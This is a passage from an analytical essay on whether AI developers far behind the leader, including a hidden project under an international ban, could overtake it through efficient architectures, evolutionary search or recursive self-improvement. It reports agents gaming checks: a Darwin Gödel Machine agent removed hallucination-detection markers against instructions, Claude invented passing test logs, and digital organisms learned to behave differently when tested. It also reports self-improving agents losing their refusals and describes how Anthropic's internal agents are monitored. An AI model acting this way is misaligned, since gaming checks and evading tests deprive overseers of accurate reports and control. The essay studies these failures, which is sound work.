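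Brain cells communicate in brief pulses, or spikes, and use little energy between them. SpikingBrain imitates this by turning many of the numbers inside the model into counts of spikes. About 69 per cent of these counts are zero, so a chip designed for the purpose could skip the corresponding calculations. SpikingBrain also replaces most of the transformer's attention mechanism, which relates each part of a text to the rest, with versions that need less computation. Its developers report that the larger of their two models has 76 billion weights, and that the smaller one starts answering more than 100 times as fast on a text of 4 million tokens. They say that quality is comparable to that of open transformers.

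Much of that quality comes from the standard method, however, because the SpikingBrain team started with Qwen2.5-7B, a transformer Alibaba had already trained, and converted it. The conversion used about 150 billion tokens and less than 2 per cent of the compute needed to train such a model from scratch. That percentage excludes the compute Alibaba used, so it is a poor guide to how much a developer without a trained transformer would need.

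The team's motives are mixed as well. A shortage of Nvidia chips may explain why it used MetaX hardware, but an institute with a long-standing interest in the brain might have built SpikingBrain anyway. Hannas and colleagues quote Xu Bo, the institute's director and one of the paper's authors, in favour of learning methods closer to the brain's. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) describes a second version and makes clear that the first version's more than fortyfold energy saving was theoretical.

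### MiniMax and cheaper attention

MiniMax is the clearest case of a shortage causing a change of design. An ordinary transformer compares each token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, which becomes very expensive for agents that work through hundreds of thousands of tokens. Linear attention avoids most of this work by keeping a running summary of fixed size. In its simplest form, the model updates the summary at each token t as follows:

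S_t = S_(t−1) + k_tᵀ · v_t

Here S is a table of numbers, k_t is a list of numbers that serves as a label for the token, and v_t is another list that holds the token's content. The raised T means that k_t is turned on its side, so that the product is a table. The model then reads from S instead of going back to the text. The computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but the model can't recover a detail that S didn't preserve precisely.

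In 2025 MiniMax released MiniMax-Text-01, a model that combined linear attention with ordinary attention, called full attention. Its next model, M1, used the same combination. *MiniMax-M1* reports that reinforcement learning for M1 took three weeks on 512 Nvidia chips, which cost about $535,000 to rent. In October 2025 MiniMax released M2, which used full attention in every layer, and users asked why the company had gone back.

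In its post *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, MiniMax (2025) asked whether anyone with infinite compute would bother with kinds of attention that use less of it, and concluded that "the race for efficient attention is a race to save compute". Companies rarely say what they would have done with more chips, so this is unusually direct evidence that a shortage drove a technical choice.

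MiniMax's model combining linear and full attention needed less compute than one using only full attention, and did as well in small-scale tests and on the standard benchmarks of the time. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at reasoning that depends on linking several pieces of information. MiniMax devised new tests for this weakness and improved the model until it seemed to catch up, but had no way of knowing whether the tests would still be reliable at an even larger scale. Linear attention was also more sensitive to rounding errors, and its software was less mature.

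While designing M2, the company also tried sliding-window attention, in which some layers see only the most recent stretch of text. It trained several versions on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. In one comparison from *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the sliding-window model matched full attention on general knowledge (85.6 against 85.5) and on finding information in texts of 32,000 tokens (99 for both), but scored 72 against 90 on picking out the most common words in texts of 128,000 tokens. After further training on example answers, it also did worse on a test of fixing real software (50.2 against 54.7), although it did better on a few shorter tasks. A developer that checked only the popular tests would have missed most of the damage.

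Finding such problems takes a lot of compute. MiniMax notes the irony, since limited compute is its reason for studying attention that uses less of it. Finding them should be even harder for a far-behind developer whose method has less in common with the transformer, because that developer could rely less on other people's tests and software.

MiniMax tried again within eight months. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu et al., 2026) describes the design behind its next model, M3. A small component scans the whole text and picks out 16 blocks of 128 tokens, and full attention then runs on only those 2,048 tokens. In a test model with 109 billion weights, this reduced the attention computation per token by a factor of 28.4 for a text of a million tokens. Full attention covers hundreds of times fewer tokens, but the overall saving is smaller because the small component still has to scan the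 whole text. The team found that quality was on a par with the ordinary design. MiniMax had once believed the same about its earlier combination, so it would be reasonable to wait for more evidence.

This seems to give Premise 2 only limited support. MiniMax changed its design to save compute, gave up the change when quality suffered, and later found a version that stays closer to the original. Lai and colleagues say they chose a form of attention that could reuse existing software and hardware as far as possible. Every one of these models was still a transformer that learned from trillions of tokens and then improved through reinforcement learning. Well-funded developers also save money in this way. OpenAI used sliding windows in gpt-oss, an open model, which surprised MiniMax's engineers.

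MiniMax has also taken a step towards one of the four unproven methods. Its M2.7 model investigates failed training runs and edits the software it relies on to use tools and carry out tasks. The company calls this an early form of "self-evolution" and says it relieves one of the most expensive bottlenecks in development, the need for people to take part. Its stated reason is therefore a shortage of skilled labour. The leaders use their models for research in similar ways.

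### What happened when OpenAI overtook Google

OpenAI was a newcomer that overtook an established developer, DeepMind, with an unproven method. In the 2010s, much of DeepMind's best-known work relied on reinforcement learning, and its AlphaZero program mastered several games without studying human play. OpenAI, founded in 2015, spent a few years exploring different ideas and then committed to scaling up transformers before anyone had shown how far that would go.

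Radical Ventures attributes the choice to a conviction that Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, had formed in earlier research, including work on AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images that showed in 2012 how well scaling could work. So this bet, too, came from an earlier belief. It also needed increasing amounts of compute, because the idea was that bigger models would be better. A developer that couldn't buy chips could not have followed it through.

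Google's reaction bears more directly on Premise 2. Once ChatGPT had put OpenAI ahead, Google's two AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, hurried to catch up by building their own large language models. Falling behind made them change direction, but towards the leader's method. Silver, who still preferred the older approach, eventually left to pursue it elsewhere.

Google is not a far-behind developer in the sense used here, since it had the chips to copy OpenAI at full scale. A company with a tenth as many chips might have found imitation less attractive. Choosing a famous success also introduces bias, because small teams that tried a strange method and failed leave few records. Still, the case weakens the idea that a developer that has lost its lead will look for a method nobody else is using.

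### Open companies and hidden projects

On the open market, developers with little compute mostly copy, economise and sell cheaply, and most of those with more unusual methods already believed in them. A hidden project under an international ban might not behave the same way, because many of these companies' choices depend on things it wouldn't have.

Probably most important, open companies can do tolerably well in second place. MiniMax can earn money with a model that is cheaper and somewhat worse than the leader's. A neolab that falls short can sell itself to a bigger company. A hidden project can't openly sell a cheap product or advertise for a buyer. If its backers want to overtake the sanctioned project, being almost as good may be worth little to them, and the gamble in the 5 per cent example starts to look sensible. The behaviour of open companies may therefore lead us to underestimate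 how willing a hidden project would be to gamble on an unproven method.

But a failed training run can also hurt a hidden project more than a company on the open market. The company can rent more chips the next month if it still has the money. The hidden project may have no safe way to rent chips or replace broken ones, and each wasted month gives inspectors longer to find it. Epoch AI's point that small developers lose less from a failed gamble may not apply to such a project. MiniMax needed expensive tests to discover what was wrong with a change to one component of a transformer. A project with fewer chips that is considering a bigger change might reasonably stick with a recipe it knows will work.

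Staffing would also constrain a hidden project. The founders of neolabs come overwhelmingly from the leading companies and universities, and more than 40 of them used to work at DeepMind. They can recruit by describing their idea in public. A hidden project would have to choose from people it could approach safely, or whom a government could assign to it. Its choice of method might then depend less on its compute than on what those people already knew. For example, scientists who had spent their careers on brain-inspired networks would probably propose using them. This is one reason to pay attention to China's state institutes, even if the chip shortage didn't create their programmes.

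The team needn't be large at first. Recursive started with fewer than 30 employees, which would be easy enough to conceal, but a $410 million computing contract would be much harder to hide.

SpikingBrain suggests that a cautious hidden project could download an existing open model, convert it to a design that needs less compute and run it on whatever chips it had, all without access to the leader's newest systems. But the SpikingBrain team claims only that its models are comparable to ordinary open ones, so a project that stopped there would have a more efficient version of an old model. MiniMax published an account of what went wrong with its more efficient attention method, and other open developers can learn from it and reply. A hidden project can read such accounts, but it would have to find its own mistakes without asking for advice.

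A hidden project might also have less need to change method, depending on how strictly the regime restrains the leader. If an agreement stopped all further progress, the leader would stay where it was while the project caught up. If the project had one-thirtieth of pre-deal compute, as the AI Futures Project estimates, and algorithms became three times as efficient every year, it could catch up in ln 30 / ln 3, or about 3.1 years, by improving the standard method. However, that rate comes from a whole industry publishing papers and running experiments, and a project working alone would almost certainly be slower. The project would have more reason to try another method the longer it expected to take and the sooner it expected inspectors to find it.

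## Open-ended evolutionary search

A developer that wants a different method could automate much of the search for one. Open-ended evolutionary search does this by creating new programs from a broad collection of earlier ones, not just the best one.

Most machine learning is what *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) calls directed search. The designer chooses a formula for success, and a procedure adjusts the system until it scores as well as possible. In pretraining, the formula is the loss. In open-ended search, the designer instead sets up conditions under which new things keep appearing and hopes that some turn out to be valuable. The main reason to do this is that early results are a poor guide to an idea's eventual value. For many years AI researchers couldn't tell how far deep neural networks would go, and a search that kept only the best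 performer of the day would have discarded them.

### One turn of the cycle

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to coding agents, programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier imagined a "Gödel machine", an AI that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change would help. Nobody can prove in advance that a change will help a real AI system, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their cycle has five steps.

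1. The system keeps an archive of agents with their test scores. At the start it holds a single agent.
2. It picks a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and for agents with few offspring.
3. A language model reads a record of the parent's failures and suggests one improvement, and the parent edits its own code to make it.
4. The new agent takes the test.
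5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The odds in step 2 depend on a weight for each agent:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the share of test tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30 per cent but has no offspring gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. Every agent without a perfect score keeps some chance of becoming a parent.

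This search is only partly open-ended because the test score gives it a fixed direction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that letting the tasks evolve too would make it more open-ended.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

The search could change the code around the language model, including the agent's tools, its instructions and the order in which it worked. The language models stayed fixed, as did the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. Over 80 rounds, the agents gained mostly sensible conveniences, such as the ability to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single passage of text, and to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best.

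The team used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent must fix reported problems in real software, and in Polyglot, it must solve programming exercises in several languages. The team also removed parts of the method to find out which mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench, % solved | Polyglot, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full method | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always breeds from the top scorer | 39.7 | 30.0 |
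| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

These scores come from subsets of the benchmarks, which cost less to run. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the improvement was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Still, the archive seems to have helped, because the line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored worse than their parents, and a search that bred only from the top scorer might have abandoned it. The final agent did about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent that SWE-bench's organisers had checked, which solved 51.0 per cent of the same tasks.

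One run of the search on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, which almost any developer could afford. But that figure excludes most of the compute behind the result, just as SpikingBrain's training cost excluded Alibaba's. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes, and OpenAI's o1 diagnosed the failures. The search made better use of models that leading companies had already trained, but produced no new one.

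The leader can also use whatever such a search finds. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the agent evolved on SWE-bench, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent in the starting agent. The gain was much smaller on Polyglot, where the agent evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. The team counts this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the evidence seems weak.

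### Two ways around the tests

In long sessions, Claude sometimes wrote out a command to run tests and made up results showing that every test had passed, without running anything. The agent then worked from this invented log as though its changes had passed the tests. Zhang and colleagues describe this as hallucination by the language model. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, describes it as reward hacking on its web page *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. If it was hallucination, the fault came with the standard model and is little evidence about evolution.

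The second case is harder to attribute to the model alone. The team set the system to work on reducing hallucinations. They had the agent's code insert markers whenever it really used a tool, so that a checking program could recognise faked tool use in the model's text. Agents with fewer hallucinations scored higher, up to a maximum of 2.0. One agent reached 1.67 through legitimate changes, such as deleting claims about tools it hadn't used. Another scored 2.0 after only two rounds of changes by removing the markers, against explicit instructions. This left the checker with nothing to detect, although the model was still hallucinating.

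A search that selected only by score would have chosen the second agent. The team had hidden the checking code from the agents, and reports that this kind of gaming was more common when the agents could see that code. People caught the trick because the archive recorded every change.

### The same idea at a leading developer

Google DeepMind also uses evolutionary search. Its *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a system of the same name in which Google's Gemini models propose changes to programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. The user usually supplies the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

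AlphaEvolve searches for algorithms rather than for a better version of itself. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that on 54 sizes of matrix multiplication, a basic operation in AI, it matched the best known method for 38 and beat it for 14. One of its methods multiplies two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 steps, one fewer than the previous record, which dated from 1969. VentureBeat reported at the launch that Google was already using AlphaEvolve in its data centres, chip designs and AI training. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system's algorithms as deployed across critical parts of the company's infrastructure.

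A far-behind developer that hopes to overtake the leader through evolutionary search is at a disadvantage. The leader has a stronger model to propose changes and more chips to test them on. It also gains more from the same percentage saving in compute because it uses more compute.

A developer with few chips needs to get by with fewer trials. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), each candidate program ran for about five hours on one chip. At that rate, one chip would need about a month for 150 trials and nearly three years for 5,000.

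Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) tried to reduce the number of programs that an evolutionary search has to test. Their system, *ShinkaEvolve*, from Sakana AI, compares each proposed program with those it already has. If two are nearly identical, a language model judges whether the difference matters, and the system drops trivial variants before testing them. It also tracks which language models have produced the largest improvements and uses those more often.

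One test problem was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's solution within 150 trials, whereas earlier systems typically needed thousands. Circle packing takes little compute and has an exact score, so the reduction in trials may not be as large on other problems. But the team also used ShinkaEvolve on a small part of language-model training, a formula that spreads work evenly among the sections of a model, and reports that it found new versions. This is closer to what a developer would need to improve its models.

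Lange and colleagues released their code, and others have built similar tools. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems and gives good results for its cost with models anyone can download. A hidden project could therefore run such a search on its own machines without buying access to a leader's model, which would leave a record of its queries.

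Later work has loosened some of the restrictions in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists as a successor, guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descent performs, since a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. A 2026 system called Hyperagents lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, so less of the system stays as people wrote it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this has improved performance across several domains.

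### Evolving from nothing, and from a trained model

Natural evolution produced human intelligence without a language model to suggest mutations, so a developer might try to repeat the process on a computer without using the leader's models. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on forecasting transformative AI from biological comparisons estimated that animal nervous systems performed roughly 10^41 operations over evolutionary history. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so by that estimate repeating evolution would take around 25 million billion times as much compute.

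An engineered search might need far less computation than evolution did, because natural selection favors survival and reproduction, and most animals were never on the way to human intelligence. But even with a billionth of the computation, the search would still take 10^32 operations, about a million times as many as a frontier training run in 2025. Simulating a world for the creatures to live in would add to that total, since Cotra's figure counts only nervous systems. Smaller attempts have produced interesting ecologies but nothing like general intelligence. In Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s that Ecoffet and colleagues describe, programs that copied themselves in a shared memory evolved into parasites, and then into parasites of parasites.

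The search takes far less compute when it starts from a trained language model, because the model can already program, while random changes to a program usually break it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, about half of the new agents could still edit code, and the benchmark score more than doubled in 80 rounds.

The language model limits how far the search can go, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. To get past that limit, a developer would have to evolve its training method, which makes every trial a training run. Trying 150 methods on small models at 10^20 operations each would take 1.5 × 10^22 operations, a tiny fraction of what DeepSeek used for R1. But if a reliable test takes 10^24 operations, the same 150 trials would take 1.5 × 10^26, which is more than a far-behind developer is likely to have. Evolutionary search therefore has the same problem as human inventors with few chips, who can't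 rely on small tests to identify the ideas that work at large scale.

For now, this kind of search seems to help developers get more out of existing models but to be of little help in overtaking the leader. That could change if someone finds a way to evolve training methods at small scale and predict which will work at large scale.

### Creativity against control

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that open-ended search is harder to make safe than directed search because the designer influences the result only indirectly. They distinguish what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents end up pursuing. In directed search, the reward is usually a fairly direct, though often flawed, translation of what the designer wants, whereas in open-ended search it may be little more than a guess about which conditions will produce something good.

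Human beings are their main example. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and it produced people who feel hunger and sexual desire because those feelings helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. When the environment changed, people kept the desires but used birth control and ate enough to make themselves ill. An agent that evolved in a simulation might likewise acquire aims that fit its rewards there but lead to quite different results in the real world.

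If the designer tightens the rules to permit only changes with foreseeable effects, the search will miss the unexpected ideas that were the reason for using it. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that rules may stop working as the system changes, so people have to keep revising them.

Even very simple evolving programs have got around rules their designers thought were clear. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) presents a selection of such stories from 90 submissions by researchers. In one, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there, while still copying quickly in the main population. In another, an evolving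 program had to produce output that matched a reference file. It deleted the file and produced no output, which counted as a perfect match. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a much more capable system, did the same kind of thing when it removed its markers.

These stories show that programs can evolve to evade a safety test without understanding it, as long as the programs that evade it leave more offspring. Reward hacking also occurs in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the stories aren't evidence that evolution is worse.

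People can, however, reshape what evolution has made. They turned wolves into friendly dogs, and breeders have produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But the cane toads introduced to Australia did nothing about the problem they were meant to solve and wrecked local ecosystems. Ecoffet and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from these cases, but they point out that a gap between what a system was rewarded for and what it aims for can be good. Human concern for justice or for strangers goes well beyond what natural selection rewarded, and a system that pursued its original reward with perfect consistency could be worse. Nobody knows whether agents evolved on a computer would come to care about people.

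The argument applies most strongly to evolution from scratch, which nobody can afford. Systems that evolve the code around a trained language model start with whatever approximation of human values the model has learned and its training to refuse harmful requests. The worry with these systems is that the search may make that training ineffective.

### What happens to refusals

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested this on agents that improve themselves in several ways. They looked for "misevolution", their term for unintended harmful changes, in an agent's language model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). Not all of these agents use evolutionary search. The closest example is the workflow experiment, in which a program proposed changes to an agent's code and kept the ones that did well on a programming test.

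After 20 rounds, the team asked the starting agent and the best one to write harmful code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. The new workflow made three attempts at each task and combined them into one answer. The combining step favoured detailed solutions, and the most detailed solution to a harmful request was often the most harmful, even though nothing in the workflow looked dangerous.

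Memory had a similar effect. A coding agent initially refused 99.4 per cent of harmful requests. It then worked through three rounds of software problems and wrote down strategies that had helped. When given those strategies, it refused only 54.4 per cent. In a customer-service simulation, another agent's behaviour was stable for 50 rounds and then suddenly deteriorated. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings.

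Models that trained themselves on tasks they had created also became less safe, even though the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. These comparisons matter for Premise 4 because each one compares a standard model before and after self-improvement. The team's remedies helped only a little. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised its refusal rate to 66.9 per cent. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training.

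The results on tools are weaker evidence. Across eight language models, agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it for a riskier one behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. The team did not compare these agents with ones that wrote a new tool each time, so the figure may just reflect how often language models write insecure code. Agents also agreed to adopt almost all the programs in which the team had hidden malicious code, but that is a failure to spot malware, and the agents hadn't evolved beforehand.

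Most of the stronger results concern refusals. An agent that refuses less is more useful to a criminal, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it has acquired aims of its own. The experiments do show that improving an agent on one measure can undo safety training that nobody was measuring. A far-behind developer that evolves its agents purely for capability would probably get the same result unless it kept testing for safety.

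### Reading and confining evolved code

Defenders of this kind of search can reply that people can read what it produces. The Darwin Gödel Machine's changes are ordinary Python, and its archive records where each one came from, so a person can trace a fault and go back to an earlier version. Zhang and colleagues also ran every agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that kept it from altering the host computer, with time limits and little internet access. They found no sign of malicious behaviour. Some evolved programs' results are even easier to trust. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication rechecked their result in exact arithmetic, so its correctness doesn't depend on how the program found it.

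This reply is good for small experiments that evolve code around a frozen model, but weaker when the aim is a generally capable system, because nobody has an exact test for whether such a system is safe. Reading the code doesn't always help either. The workflow looked harmless, and Shao and colleagues found the danger by running the agent on harmful requests and then working backwards. A few people can review 80 changes, but a search with thousands of trials would need more reviewers than a small or hidden project is likely to have. Zhang and colleagues also warn that repeated self-modification could make the code too complex to follow.

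Sandboxing the search protects the outside world only until the developer deploys the winning agent. If the search extends to training methods, as Zhang and colleagues hope, people will still be able to read the training script, but it will produce a new set of weights, which are much harder to interpret.

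## Recursive self-improvement with little compute

An evolutionary search over training methods becomes recursive self-improvement when the model each round produces runs the next round. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine that could design better machines than people can would design a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The idea appeals to a developer with few chips because the gains come from software. If each improvement makes the next one easier, a small programme might build a large advantage without buying more hardware.

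*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* disagrees with Good that the explosion would unquestionably happen. Even if AI took over all the research, progress could slow down if new ideas became hard enough to find. The paper therefore distinguishes automation from "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress with no extra people or chips.

### How much of the work AI takes over

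In the mildest form of recursive self-improvement, AI improves only the software around a model, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In a more ambitious form, a model rewrites the code that trains its successor. In the most ambitious form, AI does all the research, including choosing what to study, designing experiments and deciding what goes into the next model.

At each of these levels, a programme is more aggressive the fewer checks people make between generations. Checks take up a growing share of the time as AI speeds up everything else. Human review of code has already become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If review takes a fifth of the time and AI makes the rest of the work instantaneous, the whole job goes only five times as fast. A developer in a hurry can exceed that limit by skipping review.

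Anthropic hasn't done that, but people see little of what its agents do. According to the company's own figures, reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people received about 50 of them. An aggressive programme would have even less oversight.

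### When progress speeds up

Whether the loop accelerates depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so research goes faster. But the easy ideas run out, so each further improvement takes more research. Davidson, who works on these questions at the research group Forethought, asks how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Call that number r. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and twice as good software means twice as much research per day, then each doubling of software takes

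2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, stays steady if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With r = 1.5, the next three take about 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. With r = 0.7, the second takes about 16 months and the third about 22. When r = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. This is the formal meaning of an intelligence explosion, though in reality some resource would run out first.

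*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with the caveat that they rely on limited data and simplified models. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also think the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. But the historical data come from a period when companies were adding both people and chips. Each year, staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If much of the progress came from the added chips, extra AI researchers on a fixed number of chips would achieve less than these estimates of r suggest.

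### AI researchers still need experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the problem with a standard formula from economics:

R = [γ · E^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here R is research effort, E is compute for experiments, L is labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on experiments. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, labour and experiments are substitutes, so a team with few chips can make up for them with more thinking. When it is below 1, they are complements, and extra thinking soon achieves little without extra experiments. (At exactly 1 the formula takes a different form.)

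Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a far-behind developer has 10. Each uses half to run AI researchers and half for their experiments, and γ is 0.5. The gap in research effort is tenfold whatever σ is, because AI researchers also run on chips. A small company could perhaps hire as many people as a large one, but it can't run as many copies of an equally good AI. Now suppose the far-behind developer makes its AI researchers ten times as productive, while the leader's stay the same.

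| | Complements (σ = 0.5) | Substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's research effort | 50 | 50 |
| Far-behind developer's, at the start | 5 | 5 |
| Far-behind developer's, with AI researchers ten times as productive | 9 | 22 |
| Productivity gain it needs to match the leader | No gain is enough | 28-fold |

If labour and experiments are complements, the lack of experiments caps the smaller developer's effort at 10, however good its AI researchers become. Moving nearly all its chips to experiments would raise the cap only to 20. If labour and experiments are substitutes, the developer could instead move chips from experiments to labour, and a 19-fold gain would then be enough, assuming the leader learns nothing in the meantime.

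Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to the prices of labour and compute between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives σ = 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's second version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, on the theory that a company has to test its ideas on models close in size to its best. As those models grew, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This version gives σ = −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a value below zero, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. They show that software alone could then cause an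 explosion only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would have set one off anyway. They find this fairly implausible.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training. They took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that, for the same company and year, experiments used about 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs only 10 per cent. The error would cancel out if the true ratio were constant, but it could badly distort the second result if the ratio changed over time.

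Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which the group labels a rough note, counts the shortage of compute among the strongest objections to such an explosion. One reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments because they choose them more carefully and learn more from small ones. Another is that the formula gives a ceiling only if someone assumes how scarce labour is now. If a company had today's chips and a single slow researcher, anyone who assumed that its labour and chips were already in balance, as in the example above, could reach the absurd conclusion that a thousand more researchers would at most double its progress. Real companies may also have more chips than their researchers can use well. This second reply is more encouraging for the leader than for a developer whose chips are already scarce.

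The second version is more favorable to small developers in one respect, because progress depends on how many experiments a developer can run at the size of its own best model. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips, training models with a tenth of the compute, can run as many of these experiments as the leader. Read literally, the formula implies that the smaller developer's algorithms would improve about as fast as the leader's, so the tenfold gap would stay the same. But those improvements would be ones that work at its own small scale.

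### What AI has managed so far

Improving training code is the test closest to what a poor developer could afford. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent speedup, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 to spend on improving an already highly tuned version, and they made only small contributions, The Decoder reports. At larger scale, Google's AlphaEvolve found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent, according to Whitfill and Wu.

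In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such an agent to a robot that can pick only the low apples. If that is right, a developer could gain quickly from its first agents and then very little until it had better ones.

Tests of the whole research process are rarer. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) drew lessons from only four attempts at autonomous research. It found weaknesses in both the AI's judgment of what was worth pursuing and its execution of the work, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2025) found that AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with people's, though a rating doesn't show whether an idea would work.

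Most of the more impressive figures are self-reported. OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to an OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026), the median researcher was spending around $600 a day on coding agents in late August, up from almost nothing in February. A company of 50 researchers could match that for $30,000 a day, so even a small developer can afford the agents, but it would have much more trouble paying for the experiments they propose.

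Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). The share of work at AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises, rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent by August. None of the work had reached AL5. Anthropic bases the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledges that its own models did the rating.

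Such figures are hard to convert into faster research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey about the usefulness of AI provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much they gain from AI.

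METR's own investigation, published on 5 November 2026, drew on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had claimed a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold, but not a sustained doubling, in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which it said helped mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone.

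This is the best outside evidence so far, but outsiders can't fully check it. The benchmark scores are Anthropic's, and the company redacted most of what METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, but this figure came from informal polls and interviews.

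### Whether the loop sustains itself

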